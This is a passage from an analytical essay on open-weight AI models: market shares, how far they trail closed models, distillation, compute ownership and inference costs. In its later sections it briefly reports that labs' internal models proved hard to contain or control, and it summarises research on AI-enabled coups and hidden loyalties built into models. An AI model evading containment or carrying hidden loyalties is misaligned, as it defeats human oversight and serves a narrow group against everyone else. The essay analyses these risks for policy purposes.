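Large companies, by contrast, mostly pay for closed models. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), by Tully, Redfern and colleagues for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that three providers hold 88% of American enterprise API use, with Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, which Menlo attributed partly to Meta's Llama falling behind. Chinese open models had only 1%. The estimates come from a November 2025 survey in which 495 people who make AI decisions at US companies said what share of their work went to each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and checked the results against public financial figures where it could.

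Menlo has invested in OpenRouter and in Anthropic, which leads by Menlo's count. Its market-share figures are estimates of spending on API use, so a company that runs an open model on its own servers probably barely shows up. The figures also predate Kimi K3 and most of the growth of 2026, but newer data point the same way. Ramp, which businesses use to manage their spending, counts how many of its customers pay for model-serving platforms, which mostly sell access to open models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that among businesses that buy AI, the proportion paying for these platforms rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. In June, 42.4% of businesses in Ramp's data were using Anthropic and 39.5% were using OpenAI.

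The few businesses that pay for these platforms are unusually heavy users of AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts their median AI spending in June at $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that buy AI. This makes sense, because a 90% discount justifies far more engineering effort at a company with an enormous bill than at one that spends a few hundred dollars a month. It also supports the anti-monopoly argument, since the customers most able to leave a closed seller are the ones it would most want to keep.

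In late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Their programming work went to the models with the highest test scores, and their translation work to those with the lowest. Menlo thinks customers with demanding uses such as coding care little about price and will pay for better results. Cheap models can therefore take over a huge volume of routine work while most of the money still goes to the developers whose models are best at hard tasks.

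Concentrated revenue alone doesn't show that the closed companies have market power. In the example with the $8 ceiling, if half the customers bought the closed model at $8 and half bought the open one at $3, the closed seller would take 73% of the revenue while charging a fifth of what it could without a rival. The same share could come from customers who want to leave but can't.

### What keeps customers where they are

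Vipra and Korinek worried that businesses were building on a few companies' APIs without knowing how easily they could switch if prices rose. They also noted that a provider can cut off a customer that competes with it. Open weights eliminate the risk of being cut off, because customers keep their copies, but they make switching only somewhat easier. A business that dislikes its host can move to another and keep the same model, although hosts sometimes run slightly altered versions, for example with the weights stored less precisely. Moving from a closed model to an open one is harder, because the business has to check that its software works with a model that behaves differently.

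Customers appear to stay with closed models for reasons other than price and test scores. In mid-2025 the open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of coding and graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Across all models, Nagle and Yue estimate that open ones were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones with similar prices and scores. They suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and wariness of foreign models as possible reasons, but can't separate their effects. The tests may also miss things that customers notice.

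Nagle and Yue estimate that customers would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on tests. That figure is probably much too high. They projected Menlo's estimate of spending in the first half of the year forward to a market of $35.1 billion, but Menlo's own year-end total for model APIs was $12.5 billion. At the same rate of saving, that gives about $9 billion. If customers had good reasons for not switching, part of even that smaller sum wouldn't be a saving.

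Developers' accounts suggest that much of the difficulty of using open models is practical. The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026 (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). It found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure, 26% security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Companies that sell closed models include security certifications and privacy guarantees as standard, whereas a business that hosts its own model has to arrange these itself. The survey gives every developer equal weight, so one who tries a small model on a laptop counts as much as one who runs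 a bank's customer service.

Customers can still switch between closed companies. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of enterprise spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Critics of open release can reasonably point out that competition between closed companies caused this shift, and that the open models' share was shrinking at the time. Advocates can answer that three sellers are few enough to start following one another's prices, and that having open models as an alternative matters most when they do. Vipra and Korinek knew of no collusion when they wrote, but thought the companies might have a motive for it.

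### Applications, chips and cloud services

The strongest argument that open weights limit market power may concern the products built on models. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed the question for the White House. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* concludes that open weights are unlikely to have much effect on the industry that builds advanced models, because so few organisations have the computing power and other resources to take part. The agency expects more benefit in applications. A start-up that makes a legal research tool or a customer service system can begin with a free model, adapt it to its field and compete with much larger firms, without fear that a supplier with a rival product will cut it off.

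Kapoor and colleagues also expect the gains to come mainly in these downstream markets rather than in chips or cloud computing, which a few companies dominate. Every host has to buy or rent chips, so when competition pushes the price of running a model down to cost, much of what customers pay goes to hardware suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues add that open developers generally can't see how people use their models, so they have less information than closed developers for improving the next version.

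The NTIA also warned that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it is, with many companies offering models and products while a few control most of the computing power and skilled staff. For example, the 90 hosts on OpenRouter are a sign of strong competition in hosting, but the list doesn't show how many companies own the machines. The agency also noted that firms have used free software to strengthen their own position by getting others to build on their technology and then charging for something else. A company that gives away a model can still make money from the cloud service that runs it.

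## How far open models trail the closed frontier

How well open models hold down prices, or offset a laboratory's private advantage, depends largely on how far they trail the closed ones.

An open model's lag on a test is the time from the date a closed model first scored at least as high to the date the open model's weights were published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. On the index that Raschka uses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release.

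The gap then grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Suppose a new open leader appears every four months and is three months behind when it arrives. The lag climbs from three months to seven, then drops back to three when the next leader appears, so it averages five months. Both three and five months are correct figures for the lag, the first measured at release and the second averaged over every day.

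By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 trailed the closed frontier by 71 days at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Amazon's Ergo by 175. These figures show no trend, and four models are too few to establish one.

### Why estimates run from two months to ten

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely over that period. In the summer of 2024 the open model Llama 3.1 was level with the closed leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

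In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The one-month increase from the earlier estimate is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had also changed how it calculated the average.

Epoch's test for whether an open model has caught up is lenient. Because the index is an estimate, Epoch recalculated it many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. In the May analysis, it counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. That version most closely matches the definition above.

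In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) also saw a steady gap of about six months, and thought the future lag would most likely be six to nine months. Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2 and is one of their keenest advocates, has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

A different index gives a wider range of lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a snapshot from June 2026, uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Of 324 open models, 23 outscored every earlier open model. Their lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. Less than six months earlier, Epoch's index had shown no gap. Part of that difference is a real change in the gap, and part comes from the choice of tests.

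The measured gap depends on whether developers can see the test questions in advance. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private ones. These figures are based on how long after the first closed model an open model reached each of several score thresholds on each benchmark. Epoch suspects that open developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. They may also fail to remove test questions from their training data.

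Private tests could exaggerate the gap, though. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosts instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host lowers the score. Even so, public tests probably understate how far open models lag on unfamiliar work.

SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about open models. It divides the history into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, that took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated R1. For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, it took 4.8 or 6 months, depending on whether Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 counts as the starting point. SemiAnalysis says the catch-up time halved with each era, but that overstates a fall from 8.5 months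 to 6, and three eras are limited evidence of a trend.

By the time an open model matches the closed model that began an era, the leading closed labs have released newer ones, and they now do so more often. SemiAnalysis puts the average interval between frontier releases at 213 days in the first era and 51 days in the third. Kimi K3's lag of 95 days is nearly two release intervals at the recent rate, but would have been less than half of one in the first era.

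METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle had doubled every 5.5 months, so this lag means they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 roughly did, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours.

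In Mozilla's fit, open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in about 11 months. This extrapolation deserves little weight because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and neither Lambert nor Epoch found the gap closing nearly that fast.

Any single figure also averages over very different tasks. In scores Mozilla collected, mostly from the developers themselves, Kimi K3 led at building web pages and was half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol at working in a computer terminal. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points at professional knowledge work. Under the usual formula for Elo ratings, that gap means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts open models 6 to 7 months behind at finding and exploiting software flaws.

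SemiAnalysis' own agent tests put K3 ahead of Fable 5, yet its staff preferred Fable for their daily work. They credit Anthropic's better software around the model and also think benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for real work. A lag of four to six months seems a fair estimate for tasks that resemble the public tests. For other tasks, a longer estimate is safer, though probably still within the one-year limit given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

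### How distillation helps open developers catch up

Many open developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Poorer labs can invent more efficient methods or copy them from others, but richer labs do both as well. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from.

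A closed model's outputs are most useful for training another model when they include the working as well as the answers. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, to solve school maths problems. Before training, it solved under 1% of the test problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised this to 3.4%, while training on step-by-step solutions from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google raised it to between 52% and 55%. The low starting score suggests that part of what the model learned was how to set out an answer. On a harder set of problems, step-by-step solutions raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

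Bigger students learn more. Epoch lists results for four versions of Alibaba's Qwen, of different sizes, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1:

| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
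| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Every student model scored below its teacher. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distillation needs little data by the standards of the field. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

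In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

The US government made a more specific accusation on 22 July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's launch, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) pointed out that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration defended open models and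 ordinary distillation but objected to covert collection on an industrial scale, and it raised the possibility of sanctions. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Moonshot had more time than that, because Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to collect data from one model and use it to build another as large as K3, though Moonshot could perhaps have added some of Fable's answers near the end of training.

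In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Lambert writes that developers use distillation mostly early in a model's refinement, when the model learns by imitating roughly a million worked answers. Most of the remaining work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. Developers have been putting more and more effort into this second stage, so distillation contributes a smaller share of the final result.

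It contributes most when a developer moves into a field where its models are weak. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, either, and open models may be easier to distill from than closed ones. If Lambert is right, blocking access to Claude and GPT would slow open developers down without stopping them. (In February Lambert had still credited a large part of their catching up to distillation from closed models, while expecting it to matter less.)

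A developer that relies on distillation will tend to stay behind the model it copies, because it can't begin until that model is on sale. If collecting the outputs takes a month, training takes three and testing takes one, the developer's own model will come out five months after the original and will probably be somewhat weaker. At one release every 51 days, the closed leaders will have released about three more models by then.

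To get ahead, the follower has to discover something itself. Epoch doubts that developers with little compute will make discoveries faster than those with a lot, because testing new ideas uses most of a laboratory's compute. If a follower publishes a discovery, the leader can copy it. Lambert, however, thinks a discovery that puts open models ahead is most likely to come from China, because Chinese laboratories build openly on one another's work.

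Leading developers can also make their models harder to copy. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries of a model's reasoning than from the full text, and generally even less from answers alone. A developer can therefore hinder copying by hiding its model's full reasoning from customers. It can also sell the model only to selected customers, or not sell it at all.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

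The open models' lags above are all measured against the public frontier, and Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

AI companies routinely wait some time between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model, according to SemiAnalysis. If Anthropic's Mythos was ready by mid-February, about 114 days passed between the end of its training and the release of Fable 5. If Anthropic also had Fable 5.1's abilities in-house for 114 days before selling them, K3.1 Pro's lag at release rises from 64 days to 178, or about six months. Moonshot must also have had K3.1 Pro for some time before publishing it, so the gap between the two companies' private models would be smaller. But the 178-day lag is the relevant one for everyone else, because they get only what Moonshot publishes.

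AI companies' internal models may now be much further ahead of their released ones than a normal testing period would explain. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have internal models far more capable than anything they have released. Researchers have found the most advanced ones hard to contain or control even during internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer outsiders only narrower products, or stop training more powerful models. "Far more capable" can't be converted into months, and employees alarmed by a model may overrate it. Still, the report makes it hard to assume that the best released models are close to the best internal ones.

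If companies kept their best models in-house, the published lags would badly understate the companies' lead. The public frontier would stop advancing, open models would reach it within months, and the measured lag would fall to zero, even though the companies' private lead could be growing.

Zuckerberg called this scenario the most dangerous. The employees in Mills's report fear instead that nobody can control these models. The same model could pose both dangers.

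How much a developer's lead in capability matters depends on how long it lasts. If rivals will have the same ability in six months, the developer has only six months to exploit it. It could still do lasting harm in that time, for example by breaking into computer systems and keeping access to them. But it would have a far better chance of lasting dominance if it could use its private model to pull further ahead.

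### When the leader's AI speeds up its own research

A leading developer is most likely to pull ahead by using its model for AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from this as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The leader could then widen its lead even if its rivals kept the same share of the world's compute.

Suppose the leader starts four months ahead of a follower working at the same pace. The leader's private model then lets it work five times as fast for six months, while the follower's pace stays the same. Measured in months of work at the original pace, the leader makes 30 months of progress and the follower makes six, so the lead grows to 4 + 30 − 6 = 28 months. If the leader stopped there and the follower never sped up, catching up would take more than two years.

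Open models could let the follower speed up as well. The result depends on how much:

| Follower's pace | Follower's progress in six months | Lead in months of progress | Lag by the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 | 28 | 5.6 months |
| 2 times | 12 | 22 | 4.4 months |
| 3 times | 18 | 16 | 3.2 months |
| 4 times | 24 | 10 | 2.0 months |
| 5 times | 30 | 4 | 0.8 months |

The last column uses the ordinary definition of lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. When progress accelerates, this measure can understate how much the lead has grown. In the first row, the follower ends the six months two units past the leader's starting point. The leader passed that point after about 12 days, so the lag is 5.6 months. The lag has risen only from 4 months to 5.6, while the lead in actual progress has grown sevenfold. If the follower works at three times the old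 pace, the lag shrinks to 3.2 months even though the lead quadruples. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence of a steady balance of power when closed developers are advancing faster.

The follower's pace will depend partly on its compute and staff and partly on the models it can get. To isolate the effect of the models, suppose the follower works at the old pace until it has a model as good as the one that sped up the leader, then matches the leader's fivefold pace. The lead grows by four months of progress every month until the follower has that model, and then stops growing.

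Without help, the follower needs four months to reach that level, since it started four months behind, and by then the lead has grown from 4 months to 20. If another company openly releases an equivalent model after one month, the lead stops growing at 8 months. But if the other company takes four months, its release doesn't help, because the follower has already reached that level alone.

A rival's voluntary releases can therefore restrain a developer like this only if the rival is very close behind. On current estimates, none of the companies that publish the weights of their best models is within a month of even the public frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other and might restrain each other, but that would be competition between companies that keep their best models closed.

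The fivefold figure is made up, and there are reasons to think it is too high. AI may propose experiments much faster than a laboratory's chips can run them. New discoveries may also get harder to find, or make less difference to what a model can do in the world, in which case a 28-month lead would confer less power than it seems to.

The example also leaves out one advantage followers have, which is that copying a result is easier than finding it. Epoch mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But those teams knew such a system was possible and could study a published one. Rivals can learn much less from a leader that releases nothing, although its employees still change jobs and talk to friends at other companies.

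### Reaching the withheld model itself

When one company releases its model weights, its competitors' private models stay private. Under a voluntary system, the developer with the most to gain from secrecy can decline to release its model, so only a legal duty to release would cover that model.

Such a duty would be hard to design, because a government would have to know that the model exists, set a capability threshold and choose a deadline. The deadline matters a lot in the worked example, where a law that allowed six months before publication would take effect when the lead had already reached 28 months. The duty would also apply to the models that worry employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, and would compel a company to publish models it had failed to control in its own tests.

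A duty to share could be much narrower than a duty to publish. A law could require a developer to let auditors, several public bodies or even competitors use a withheld model on the developer's computers, where the developer could watch for misuse and cut off access. Fewer people could act as a check on the company than if it published the model, but the model would stay out of everyone else's hands.

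Research on how AI might help someone seize power points towards the narrower kind of sharing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that people who plan a coup have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. One danger they identify is that senior people in an AI company or a government could use exclusive access to AI abilities in strategy, hacking, weapons development and persuasion to gain enough power to take over. Only a few people might have this access, so even most of the company's own staff could be shut out.

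Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These recommendations support the anti-monopoly argument's main worry and the case for wide access to the strongest models, but they don't require releasing the weights for anyone to download.

Open weights help less with the other two dangers. In one, a leader replaces human personnel with AI systems that obey only that leader. In the other, a developer builds a hidden loyalty into a system that other people then rely on. Outside researchers can search a model's weights for hidden loyalties, but only if the developer has published them.

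## What compute and talent still decide when weights are free

Publishing a model's weights saves everyone else the cost of training it. They still need chips and skilled people to run the model, and far more of both to build its successor.

### The chips it takes to run Kimi K3

An AI chip has its own fast memory, and a large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit there. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion four-bit weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes ten of them.

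The published files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes, which raises the number to twelve. Part of the difference comes from the four-bit format, which also stores a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, bringing the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Moonshot also didn't use this format for some parts of the network, including the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The dimensions on Moonshot AI's model card imply about 2.72 trillion weights in the four-bit format and 55 billion outside it. If those 55 billion take two bytes each, the total is 1.45 + 0.11 = 1.56 terabytes, the size of the download.

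Twelve H200s would have only about 130 gigabytes left for users' text, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at a time. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a buyer would need two H200 servers or one server of a newer type. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more because larger groups of linked chips run the model more efficiently. The chips read weights from memory for every token they produce. A host with hundreds of simultaneous users can spread the cost of each reading over many of them, while someone who runs K3 alone pays all of it.

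If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, sixteen of them cost about $420,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses them. At Moonshot AI's price of $15 per million output tokens, the same money would buy 28 billion output tokens, ignoring input charges. An organisation that needs far fewer will usually do better to pay a host. It can still change hosts, but it has to send its data to the host and depend on the host's machines.

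Smaller models are much easier to run. A model with seven billion weights takes 3.5 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight, which fits in an ordinary laptop. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model that runs on one server 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that runs on a single chip 23 points below the top.

Running chips also takes skilled people. In SlashData's survey for Mozilla, 23% of developers named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling as an obstacle to using open models, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. Bigger companies got closed models into production more often than small ones, but had no advantage with open models. Mozilla concludes that the problem is poor tools rather than small budgets. A hosting company can supply most of the missing expertise, so the shortage of staff seems to hinder everyday use without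 preventing it.

### Two holders of the same weights

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI and a university with 1,700 H100s both ran K3 with all their computing power, OpenAI could get about a thousand times as much work out of it.

How much that helps depends on the problem. Suppose the university can make ten attempts at a problem in the time OpenAI takes to make 10,000, and both can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

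| Chance that one attempt succeeds | University, 10 attempts | OpenAI, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 1% |

Extra chips hardly matter on easy problems, where ten attempts are enough, but they almost entirely determine who can solve a problem that the model gets right once in a thousand tries. The table somewhat exaggerates this advantage, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't really independent. The advantage also applies only where answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof or a way of breaking into a program. Ten thousand business plans would be less useful, because somebody would have to work out which was best.

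OpenAI can't use all its chips on one problem. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 about half of them served customers and half did research and training. OpenAI's products had around a billion users, so there was one chip serving customers for about every 1,150 people. A firm that rents sixteen chips for 200 employees has about 90 times as much computing power per person. Customers of a giant company may therefore get less AI work each than people at a small firm with its own copy of an open model.

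A company that wanted to use AI for its own ends, though, wouldn't have to share its chips equally among its users. It could start with the half it uses for research, which it can redirect without turning any customers away. Having the same weights wouldn't give others the means to match what the company did with them.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These figures count chips in H100-equivalents based on peak operations per second, which is only a rough guide to a chip's usefulness for a given job. They also leave out chips smuggled into China and may miss some other owners.

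The biggest owners and the biggest users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers, but Google rents many of its chips to customers, and both companies use others to choose the advertisements and posts that people see. For the five American developers with the most compute, Epoch AI gives these estimates of use in December 2025:

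| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers' totals add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. On those figures, the five developers used about 38% of the running compute. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running and the developers' share was about half.

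That leaves a lot of compute for everyone else. One per cent of the world's 16 million AI chips is 160,000, which is more than the 103,000 that OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2023. A group of companies or a medium-sized government that rented that many could do more computing than the company that led the field two years earlier, and it could start with somebody else's trained model.

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips, so an organisation doesn't have to own chips to compete. Owners will even rent to rivals. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year. But Epoch AI notes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all develop their own models, so anyone who rents from them relies on a company with some reason to favour its own model over an open one. A customer using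 open weights can at least move the same model to another provider.

The spare capacity may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15% to 20% of working compute at the end of 2025. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, their share starts at 20%, their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The projection would fail if the two companies ran short of money or customers, but so far they haven't. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

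The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. People who run open models must bid for chips against the closed developers those models are supposed to restrain, so the cost of using free weights depends partly on how well the closed developers are doing.

Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals, partly because of export controls. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Moonshot had K3's weights and knew the model better than anyone, but it still had to pause new subscriptions at launch because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that many users also found K3 noticeably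 slower than the best American models.

Open release helped with this problem. A week later, Moonshot published the weights. Seven providers were selling access that day, presumably including some with chips that Moonshot could never have bought. A closed developer that runs out of chips has to turn customers away or first make a deal with a cloud company. With open weights, anyone who has spare chips and meets the licence terms can serve those customers.

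### When capability comes from running a model for longer

Compute matters more to the holder of a model if the model needs a lot of inference to perform at its best. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if developers stopped making much larger models and got most further gains from extra inference. Open weights would then be worth less to the people who download them, because they would have to pay for that inference themselves. The weights would also be less dangerous in the wrong hands, since criminals would have the same costs.

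Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference improves results about as much as five times as much training (10^0.7). By that rule, a thousandfold increase in inference is equivalent to a 126-fold increase in training. If OpenAI and the university from the earlier example each used all their chips on one problem, OpenAI would in effect be using a much better model, even though the weights were the same. The rule can't hold everywhere, and Ord warns against relying on it too heavily. Extra inference helps most with long problems whose answers someone can check, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute.

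K3's users can set its effort to low, high or maximum, and Moonshot obtained its published scores at the maximum. A downloader who can only afford the low setting will get worse performance than Moonshot published. Ord points out that for a while everyone could get the same quality of AI help for about a dollar a day, until OpenAI began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference.

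The argument that compute still matters is strongest for people who need a lot of AI work all the time. Someone with one important problem can rent chips briefly. At $3 an hour each, a thousand chips cost $72,000 for a day, which most individuals can't afford but a hospital group or a law firm can. Inference is also easier to spread across several sites than training, so the customer has more suppliers to choose from.

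Costs are falling quickly too. If the price of a given level of capability keeps dropping 60-fold every 45 months, as Mozilla found for models at GPT-4's level, work that costs $1,000 today will cost $1 in a little over six years. Richer users' costs will fall just as fast, so someone with a thousand times the budget will still be able to buy a thousand times as much. Lower costs help anyone who just needs a job done, such as a clinic translating its letters, but not someone who has to outdo a richer opponent.

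Developers have also learned to match the abilities of older models with much smaller ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that, among the major developers, the training compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold. Smaller models also generally need less computing power to run, so a user who can wait often gets the same ability on much more modest hardware.

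Ord also discusses developers spending the extra inference during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The system played the board game Go against itself, searching through thousands of possible moves, and then trained its network to predict which moves the search would select. The improved network needed less searching to play at the same level, and the process could repeat. This method puts some of the benefit of heavy inference into the weights, so releasing them passes that benefit on to everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits recent progress both to refinements after the main training run and to extra compute at the time of use, which suggests that a release still transfers quite a lot.

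Expensive inference might also make the market less concentrated. If running the model is most of the total cost, a large seller gains less from spreading the cost of training over many customers, and Ord thinks smaller companies might find it easier to compete. Expensive inference could therefore weaken the case for open weights both by making them less useful and by reducing the tendency towards monopoly that they are meant to counter.

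### What a release leaves out

Someone who wants to build a better model than K3 gets only part of what they need from the download. The training data is usually missing. Nvidia's page for K3 lists the amount of data, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as undisclosed. Mozilla's review of sixteen open releases found that this is normal. There are exceptions outside that group, such as a Swiss public consortium that, according to the same report, trained a model on public supercomputers and released the data and training code along with the weights.

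Methods spread more easily. When it announced K3, Moonshot described its new network layer designs and how it balances work across chips during training, and it promised a fuller technical report. Moonshot says that changes to design, data and training together let K3 get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as its previous model did. A rival can try these ideas, but it will have a harder time telling how much of the gain came from the designs and how much from data it can't see.

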